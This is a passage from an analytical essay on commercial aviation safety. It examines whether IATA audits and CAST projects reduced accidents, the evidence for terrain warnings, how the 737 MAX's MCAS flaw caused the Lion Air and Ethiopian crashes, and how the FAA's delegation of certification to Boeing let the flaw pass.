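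But an audit could produce the same gap without making any airline safer, by sorting safe airlines from dangerous ones. Suppose half of all airlines have one accident per million flights and half have three. If only the safer half pass the audit, audited airlines will have a third of the accident rate of the others, even though none has improved. IOSA does sort airlines, because an airline must correct every problem the auditors find before it can join the registry. IATA (2009) reported that one member lost its membership because it could not complete the process. Any accident that airline had while off the registry would be counted in the unaudited group.

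The two groups also fly different aircraft. IATA notes that unaudited airlines mainly operate turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. If unaudited airlines had made every turboprop flight, and each aircraft type had its average accident rate, the unaudited airlines' accident rate would have been about 2.3 times that of audited airlines even if audits had no effect.

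That assumption is extreme, and the aircraft may not be the problem. Turboprops flown by IATA's member airlines, nearly all of which are audited, had only 1.08 accidents per million flights. Among jets, members had 0.70 accidents per million flights and IATA's totals imply that non-members had roughly 2 to 2.5, so the type of aircraft does not explain the whole gap.

Region does not explain the difference in accident rates between IATA members and non-members. Members had lower rates in six of IATA's eight regions in 2025, though some of these comparisons are based on only a few accidents. In Africa, the rate was 1.60 for members and 22.62 for non-members, but the region had only seven accidents. In Asia-Pacific, non-members had the lower rate.

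About a quarter of the airlines on the registry are not IATA members. If the audit itself made airlines safe, these airlines should do about as well as the members. In 2024 and 2025 they had ten accidents in about 3 million flights, a total implied by IATA's rates. Their rate of more than three accidents per million flights is no better than that of the unaudited airlines. Ten accidents are too few to be conclusive, and a small error in the flight counts would change the rate considerably. Still, the result suggests that much of the gap between audited and unaudited airlines comes from the kind of airline that belongs to IATA.

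A better study would follow airlines before and after their first audit and allow for region, fleet and finances together. IATA's comparison does not do this. Finances could matter because a rich airline can more easily afford both good maintenance and an audit, but the evidence linking finances to safety is inconsistent. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, review some studies that found profitable airlines were safer, others that found no relationship, and one that found airlines with better credit ratings were safer, though the cause was unclear.

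The audit may still improve safety. According to *IATA Operational Safety Audit*, it examines an airline's procedures and documents, not its aircraft, and an airline may well fix weak procedures to pass. Registration is a useful sign that an airline is safer than average, but the ratio of 2.6 does not measure how much safer the audit made it.

### The claim of an 83 percent fall

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In response, government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 and aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80 percent in ten years.

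Robert Matthews of the FAA described the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007). Experts reconstructed the sequence of events in past crashes, listed every remedy that might have interrupted it, and scored how well each would work. They proposed 106 remedies for one type of crash. Other experts removed those that were too expensive or impractical, and combined the rest into projects that airlines, manufacturers and regulators carried out voluntarily. These groups had completed 40 of the 65 projects by October 2007.

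Matthews put the reduction in risk at 73 percent by the end of the 2007 fiscal year. Analysts reached this figure by estimating how much each project would have reduced the risk of each past accident, giving more weight to the deadlier ones. That is a sensible way to choose projects, but it relies on experts' opinions about accidents they already understood. It doesn't count later accidents, so it can't show whether the projects prevented new ones.

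The FAA later cited the 83 percent fall between 1998 and 2008. In one passage of its 2016 summary, it credited the team's approach alone, although elsewhere it shared the credit more widely. The figure can't be a simple comparison of deaths in those two years, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008.

Accident counts over longer periods are a better check. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* lists 77 serious accidents at US airlines from 1987 to 2000, equivalent to losing everyone on 43.9 aircraft. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents, equivalent to losing everyone on 13.9 aircraft. The yearly average fell 81 percent, from 3.1 aircraft to 0.6, even before adjusting for changes in traffic. The number of accidents per year only halved, so most of the gain came from fewer accidents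 that killed nearly everyone.

The fall was therefore about as large as claimed, but it took longer. Part of it may be luck, because the earlier period includes the bad run of crashes that led to the team's creation. The counts also don't show how much of the fall came from the team's projects and how much from new aircraft and rules introduced in the same years.

### Terrain and collision warnings

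A safety measure is easier to judge when it targets one kind of accident. In controlled flight into terrain, the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising the danger. In 1974, after a crash of this kind near Dulles airport outside Washington, the FAA required US airlines to install ground-proximity warning devices. According to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the requirement and two a year soon after it.

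The early device measured the height directly below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. An enhanced version, introduced in 1996, compared the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain. According to Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, two government studies of past crashes concluded that the enhanced version could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of them. The FAA made it compulsory in March 2000 and gave operators until March 2005 to install it. By May 2006, no US-registered aircraft carrying the device had flown into terrain in this way. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft anywhere had done so with a working unit.

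Better-run airlines may have installed the device first, which would make it look more effective than it is. But the device addresses a known cause, and the accidents it was meant to prevent had stopped among the aircraft that carried it. This is much stronger evidence that the device works than a fall in the overall accident rate would be. This type of accident has not disappeared worldwide, however. In July 2025, 48 people died when an Antonov An-24 turboprop flew into terrain.

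Controlled flight into terrain accounted for 8.54 of the 43.9 aircraft in the US figures for 1987–2000, or 19 percent. Even a perfect enhanced device could therefore have removed only about a fifth of the fatality risk in those years. This estimate excludes the benefit of the original device, which US airlines had been using for more than a decade.

Collision warnings are harder to judge because collisions between airborne aircraft are rare. US rules required the warnings on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats by the end of 1993. The 1987–2000 figures include two mid-air collisions, equivalent to 1.22 aircraft or 3 percent of the risk, and the 2000–2022 list has none. If two collisions happened at random over those 36 years, both would fall in the first 14 years about 15 percent of the time, so luck could explain the difference. The first period is also a poor "before" group because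 the deadline came in the middle of it. The collision-free period ended with the Washington collision of January 2025.

### New aircraft and shared credit

Loss of control in flight accounted for 60 percent of the risk in 1987–2000. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) attributes much of the progress in preventing it to flight computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. Jets with this protection have had 91 percent fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. Their overall fatal accident rate is 0.04 per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the older jets.

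Airbus has an interest in this conclusion, since its aircraft make 79 percent of the flights by the newest generation of jets. Richer and better-run airlines also probably fly more of the newest jets, so some of the difference may come from the airlines rather than the aircraft, as in the comparison between audited and unaudited airlines. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that better aircraft account for a substantial share of the gains.

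Credit cannot be divided precisely among safety measures, because several of them can prevent the same crash. Suppose a crew is descending towards a mountain, and a terrain warning, a first officer who speaks up, or a better approach procedure would each be enough to save the aircraft. Giving each measure full credit would count the same prevented crash three times.

New technology and standardisation also depend on each other. If one airliner in ten carries a terrain warning device, the device can protect only about a tenth of flights. The mandate put it on nearly every aircraft. The benefit depends on both how well the device works and how many aircraft carry it, so the credit is hard to divide between the invention and the common rule.

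The best-supported estimate for a single common requirement is therefore that enhanced terrain warnings removed up to a fifth of the US fatality risk of the late 1980s and 1990s. Standardisation as a whole has very likely contributed more, since airlines also share checklists, training, investigations and other equipment. But the accident records can't show whether it accounts for closer to a third of the improvement or nearly all of it.

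## How one design flaw brought down two 737 MAX aircraft

The terrain warning mandate spread an improvement to nearly every US airliner, and a shared design can spread a flaw just as widely. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died. A diver who was helping to recover bodies also died, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On both aircraft a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high, and a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

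### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. It had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that these engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

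Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS had two purposes. It helped the MAX meet a rule that the controls must not become lighter as an aircraft nears a stall. It also made the MAX handle enough like the NG that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

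This was an attempt at the design stability that Downer credits for airliners' reliability. But the NG's service experience could not reveal a flaw in the MAX's version of MCAS. The NG had flown more than 190 million hours without that function, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020).

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail to which the elevator is hinged. Pilots tilt the stabiliser, an adjustment called trim, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of trim, the elevator cannot counteract it.

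MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose, but only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

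In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that it had to move the stabiliser further at low speeds, so Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could tilt only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to that limit. At the normal rate of about 0.27 degrees per second, one full activation took around nine seconds.

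### Why MCAS read only one sensor

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers, each of which read only the sensor on its own side. The computers took turns running MCAS, one per flight, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it even if the other sensor was working.

Boeing could have made MCAS use both sensors, but its own assessment of the danger didn't require this. It classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "hazardous" one, the class in between, must be rarer than once in ten million. KNKT points out that only hazardous and catastrophic failures required the detailed analyses that would have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

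The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, correct the trim, and follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Boeing's pilots tested this in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but they did not simulate a failed sensor, which would also have set off several other alarms. Boeing also considered repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each one.

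The investigators' accounts differ on whether Boeing repeated the tests after it raised the limit. KNKT found that the simulator tests had never covered the full 2.5 degrees, but the NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the same rating. Neither agency suggests that the tests included the whole set of alarms.

### Two Lion Air flights

The Lion Air aircraft had shown intermittent speed and altitude faults for several days. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with a repaired one that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT concluded that the repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the readings. Photographs the engineer later supplied as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

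That night the aircraft flew to Jakarta with an off-duty first officer in the spare cockpit seat. Just after takeoff the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on for the rest of the flight, which lasted about 96 minutes. The captain saw that his own instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. As the captain looked down to get the handbook, the off-duty pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving.

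The captain then noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and he used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. By then MCAS had activated 12 times in about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. When he reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. The third pilot's warning probably helped save the aircraft, although the captain found the remedy.

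After landing, the captain reported the conflicting speed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight.

Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people aboard. MCAS activated when the crew retracted the flaps, and it activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up while the first officer looked for and then worked through the unreliable airspeed checklist. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer's corrections were too short, so the nose-down trim built up with each activation. He was eventually pulling with about 100 pounds of force, well over the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed about a minute after he took over.

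KNKT found that the pilots had each concentrated on their own task and had not coordinated well. CRM training is meant to prevent this, and the captain's 2017 training record listed his CRM as needing improvement. But the sensor fault that triggered MCAS had also given the pilots a shaking control column, conflicting instruments and a long checklist to deal with.

### The directive and the risk analysis

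On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive for every MAX. It described how a faulty sensor could affect the trim and told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser: hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot, disconnect the trim motor with the cutout switches, and trim by hand, leaving the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight. FlightGlobal notes that the directive did not mention MCAS, although Boeing sent airlines information about it around the same time.

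On 3 December the FAA finished an analysis of how many crashes the flaw would cause if nobody fixed it. It assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that 1 percent of crews would fail to carry out the directive's procedure. According to The Columbian, the result was 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the 30 to 40 years that the fleet would fly. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected crashes = expected sensor faults × share of crews who fail

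If 1 percent of crews fail, 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 faults. The number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail, so if 10 percent failed, the total would be 154.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to fix the software soon. The short-term risk also looks small under the FAA's assumptions. KNKT put the fleet at about 250 aircraft at the time of the first crash. If the 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 35 years, those 250 aircraft would have had a less than 1 percent chance of a crash in four months. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes in those months would rise to about 0.4.

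The estimate for pilots was therefore crucial, but little evidence supported it. Two crews had faced the fault by then. One had crashed, and the other had taken nearly four minutes to find the remedy with a third pilot in the cockpit. Neither crew had seen the directive, so later crews could be expected to do better, but these two flights gave no reason to think that 99 in 100 would succeed.

The FAA seems to have been much more cautious about the sensors. Boeing had recorded 25 stick-shaker warnings around takeoff, mostly caused by sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in ten million hours. At that rate, the 4,800 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year for 35 years, would have about 35 faults, far fewer than 1,540.

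The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later said the analysis had helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix. Boeing said its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's, and that an FAA review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the new software was ready. If both analyses made the same assumption about pilots, their agreement is little evidence that either was right.

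Congress later ordered a review of the FAA's method by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Their 2022 report made 13 recommendations, including that the FAA show how uncertain inputs affect its results, measure how reliably crews respond to failures, and have outsiders review analyses of serious incidents. The FAA refused to discuss its MAX analysis with the panel, so the panel's criticism is of the method in general, not of how the FAA applied it to the MAX.

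Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, described how subjective such inputs can be. For a different analysis, he had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a failure. Their answers varied greatly, and he settled on 1 in 100.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane. The captain's stick shaker came on, and once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds.

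The captain corrected only part of this movement. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then used the cutout switches, as the directive instructed. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the column. According to KNKT's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew found they couldn't trim by hand.

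About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs. The crew had apparently reconnected the motor, contrary to the directive, presumably because they had no other way to raise the nose. Five seconds after these inputs, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March. According to the FAA (2020), satellite tracking data by then resembled the record of the Lion Air flight, and wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that allowed MCAS to operate.

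### What the two crashes shared

The sensor faults were independent, since a miscalibration in a workshop does not make a bird strike in Ethiopia more likely. The common cause was a design, present in every MAX, that turned either fault into a dive.

Blaming the airline became much less convincing after the second crash, which involved an unrelated airline with different crews and mechanics. Lion Air had been easy to suspect after the first crash because it had been on the European Union's list of banned airlines from 2007 to 2016 (Fortune, 2018).

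The aircraft's defences were not independent of each other either. Pilots were supposed to be the backup if MCAS went wrong, but the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off alarms that distracted them. KNKT suggests that the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning, which was one of the main clues. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have worked on every MAX, but a software mistake meant it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

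The directive relied on much the same assumption as the design, that pilots would quickly recognise a runaway stabiliser and deal with it. It told them more about the symptoms, and the Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. But if pilots were less reliable than Boeing had assumed, both the original design and the emergency remedy would be weaker than expected.

### How much to blame on crews and maintenance

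*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. Several of their findings concerned the airline. Its pilots had flown with faulty instruments against company rules, the test of the replacement sensor was doubtful, and the captain's incomplete report left the next crew uninformed. The investigators also found that the FAA had not noticed that Xtra lacked written instructions for its test equipment. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Xtra disputed the FAA's separate findings against it and said they did not make it responsible for the accident.

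Ethiopia's investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB and its French counterpart published their own comments, which is unusual. The NTSB objected that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence of a bird strike. It also said the finding that crews lacked documentation on MCAS was misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash.

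Boeing could also say that its assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its aircraft. This makes its choice easier to understand, but it means other designs may have the same weakness. The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers of all US-certified airliners re-examine their assumptions about how crews respond.

Better maintenance or better teamwork might well have saved flight 610, since the same aircraft had survived the same fault the day before. But some sensors will always fail, and some crews will always respond slowly. Two of the three crews on these flights lost their aircraft. A safe design has to tolerate ordinary mistakes, but this one depended on pilots diagnosing a function that their manuals did not mention before the first crash.

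### Software that followed its specification

MCAS worked as specified. When it received a high angle-of-attack reading, it lowered the nose, and it did so again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. Testing it against the specification would not have revealed a fault, nor would adding a second program written to the same requirements, as on the Airbus A310.

MCAS is a counterexample to the claim that certified aviation software has never caused a crash, unless "caused" means that the program departed from its specification. MCAS did what it was specified to do and flew two aircraft into the ground, which is the outcome passengers care about. The claim is therefore evidence that the industry writes code accurately, but not that it always specifies the right behaviour.

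The missing sensor alert was a departure from the requirements, and neither Boeing nor the FAA caught it during certification. KNKT found that the alert's absence made the fault harder for pilots and mechanics to diagnose, though it didn't cause the dive.

In *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Lopes Rose traced part of the problem to the industry's methods for assessing safety. These methods focus on component failures and have limited ability to find accidents in which components work as intended but interact dangerously. They also give little guidance on identifying assumptions, such as how quickly a pilot will respond.

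### One repair for every aircraft

Boeing and the FAA changed several parts of the design so that safety no longer depended on one sensor or on a quick response from the crew.

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS read one sensor | It uses both and guards against a false reading |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It activates once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Activations could add up until the elevator was too weak | MCAS stops while pilots can still control the aircraft with the elevator |
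| A rare computer failure required a timely response from pilots | The two computers monitor each other and shut down wrong commands |
| The sensor disagreement alert needed an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |

The computer failure, which the FAA found during its wider review, had not contributed to either crash. Boeing also revised eight emergency procedures, and airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft before flying it again. Pilots now had to complete a session in a full flight simulator, a requirement MCAS had helped Boeing avoid.

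An independent board of experts from the FAA and other government agencies judged the redesign safe in November 2020, and the grounding ended after 20 months. The board also accepted a Boeing study which found that trimming by hand did not take exceptional strength within the aircraft's approved limits.

The last repairs are still to come. On 20 October 2026, the FAA certified a larger version, the MAX 10, which has an improved system for detecting false angle-of-attack readings. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that this approval requires similar protection on newly certificated 737s from October 2027 and on existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Pilots must also be able to silence false stall warnings like the one that ran throughout the Lion Air flights.

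Every MAX had the flaw from its first day in service. A single repair can also reach every aircraft, but more slowly. The final changes may not reach the whole fleet until 11 years after the first crash.

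## What delegated certification contributed to the 737 MAX failure

Certification should catch a flaw like the one in MCAS before an aircraft carries passengers. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, but by then it had handed most of the approval work to Boeing employees. Two large inquiries later examined how the MAX was certified. The FAA commissioned the first, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the second in 2020, after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

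### Who does the regulator's work

US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to qualified people outside the agency, which it has done for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers as designees. Many worked for the manufacturer, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole organisation, and an experienced company such as Boeing chooses and manages its own designees.

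These designees act for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries and Boeing managers supervise them. (Auditors of AI systems face a similar conflict when the developer pays them.) *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) notes that the unit operates separately within the company. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that designees with a concern had to try to settle it inside the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a technical method, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

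The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything novel or critical to safety. It also remains responsible for finding that the design meets the rules. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best and no regulator can employ enough engineers of its own. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 people in the unit. Those engineers also did their own certification work on five families of aircraft.

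In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the design met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. That share was not unusual. The House committee cites FAA data showing that four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. The share matters less than which tasks the FAA delegated and how much it knew about them when it did.

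### How MCAS passed through certification

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to regulators. They noted that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing designee approved the plan.

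The House committee accepts that this description was technically accurate, and Boeing has pointed out that the team decided to keep the name. But the description made it easy to miss that MCAS was new to commercial aircraft, and the FAA did not examine MCAS closely. None of the 88 issue papers that Boeing and the FAA wrote to settle questions about the MAX dealt specifically with the system.

Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had it. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the control column. The MAX's version had none of these protections, so the tanker's service experience was little evidence of how the MAX's version would behave.

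On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the change that let MCAS act at lower speeds, with much more power over the stabiliser. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA's training specialists agreed, and did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew of the redesign when he made the request. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without unnecessary detail.

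Boeing did not update the safety documents to match the new design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment never described the low-speed function. Revision C of the software covered only high speeds. The Review saw no documented safety analysis of any later revision, although the FAA certified the MAX with Revision E. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case and thought no new analysis was necessary.

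Boeing's written information about MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revised from 737 NG documents. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded in a draft review that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment.

The FAA originally kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

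Some of Boeing's designees had noticed weaknesses in MCAS that later contributed to the fatal crashes. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could mislead MCAS. Another asked in 2016 about repeated activations, after a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft. Boeing decided that this violated no requirement and made minor adjustments. Several designees also knew that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

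### A rule that looks mainly at what has changed

A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. Under the FAA's changed-product rule, parts that are changed or affected by the change normally have to meet current standards. The rest can keep its earlier approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove again that a familiar design works. This also fits Downer's account of how the industry achieves reliability, since the old parts have long service records.

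The rule can miss unchanged parts that affect a change, such as the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing did not change the sensors for the MAX, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they fell outside the certification review. But MCAS relied on their readings, so a false reading that had been a nuisance on the NG could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

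The rule also let Boeing keep an older system of cockpit alerts. Boeing argued that differences between the NG and the MAX might confuse pilots who switched between them, but some MAX pilots had never flown the NG. The MAX was the first 737 model that Air Canada bought, for example, and the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

Boeing based its assumptions about pilots' reactions on FAA guidance that allowed test pilots one second to recognise a failure and three more to respond. In four seconds MCAS could move the stabiliser by only about 1.1 degrees, which seemed manageable. If a pilot took ten seconds, the redesigned version would complete its full movement of 2.5 degrees. The reviewers found no studies supporting the four-second figure, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times.

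The reviewers said that both the FAA and Boeing followed the changed-product rule. They warned that as aircraft systems become more complex, the rules are less likely to cover every situation, so a design can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. The House committee said that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months proved that the regulatory system was broken.

### Would less delegation have caught the flaw?

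The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It thought that engineers who fully understood the function would have asked for an issue paper, which would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The review made this judgement in hindsight, but its members certify aircraft professionally.

The reviewers wrote that, with adequate oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". But the FAA's oversight of the MAX was inadequate because the agency knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved.

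Taking delegated work back from Boeing would not have been enough by itself. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the FAA's other offices. The FAA can also miss problems in its own reviews. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, the NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

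A shortage of expertise explains part of this. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the work, and very few specialists in how people interact with machines. But the shortage is hard to separate from delegation, since an agency without enough engineers has little choice but to delegate. Three unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. The warning was sound, although unions have an interest in more jobs for their members.

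There is strong evidence of a commercial motive, but weaker evidence that commercial pressure affected decisions. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 percent of the designees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former heads of the MAX programme told the House committee that they did not see undue pressure as a significant problem. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision. The notes from the 2013 meeting are better evidence, because they record that Boeing described MCAS as it did to avoid extra certification and training.

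FAA employees felt pressure too. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff invited to take the wider survey responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

Unsuitable rules would have caused trouble even if the FAA had kept every task. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, however, thought that MCAS and related features might count as a stall identification system, and FAA guidance does not accept such a system if a single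 failure can trigger it. An engineer who asked in 2016 whether MCAS fell into that category could have forced Boeing to use both sensors.

Delegation therefore probably did the most harm by letting Boeing decide what to tell the FAA. Under the old system, individual designees at least had regular contact with the agency. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would have made. That threat may have been weaker than he remembered, because the FAA rarely removed designees and in one case took more than three years to do so.

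The checks on the 737 MAX were vulnerable to common-mode failure. The designees, who were the second check, shared an employer, documents and many assumptions with the people they were checking. The FAA, the third check, depended on the same documents.

### Regulators that rely on one another

An airliner sold around the world needs approval in many countries, few of which could repeat the whole certification. Their regulators rely heavily on the regulator in the country where the aircraft was designed and check selected points themselves. This avoids much duplicated work, but if that regulator makes a mistake, all the others can miss it.

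Suppose, with invented figures, that two regulators each miss one dangerous flaw in ten. If they work independently, only one flaw in 100 gets past both. Now suppose that half the flaws the first regulator misses are absent from the manufacturer's documents, and the second regulator relies on the same documents. It will miss all of those too, and about 5.5 flaws in 100 will get past both.

Boeing's employees planned to describe MCAS to Europe's regulator as they had to the FAA, as an addition to speed trim. The European and Canadian regulators reviewed the MAX themselves, and the Europeans recommended that Boeing hand over its analysis of how failures could combine. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document and did not hand it over. The section on angle-of-attack failures would not have helped much anyway, because Boeing had not updated it after adding MCAS. The authorities had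 also harmonised their rules for changed designs, so a second regulator would have been inclined to leave the old sensors alone too.

After the second crash, other countries grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the accident, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA acted on 13 March, the last civil aviation authority to do so, according to the House committee. It had waited for data linking the two flights, while the others thought two similar crashes of a new aircraft were reason enough.

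These decisions were more independent than the original approvals because they needed much less information. A regulator can ground an aircraft without understanding its software. It also makes sense for regulators to copy each other's approvals more cautiously than each other's warnings, because a mistaken approval can kill people, while a mistaken grounding costs money.

### Reforms since the crashes

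In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each member of a manufacturer's ODA unit. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. These provisions closely match the failures with MCAS, but they depend on the FAA having enough experts to use the information it receives.

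The early signs were mixed. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, during the process meant to make the MAX safe to fly again. The inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

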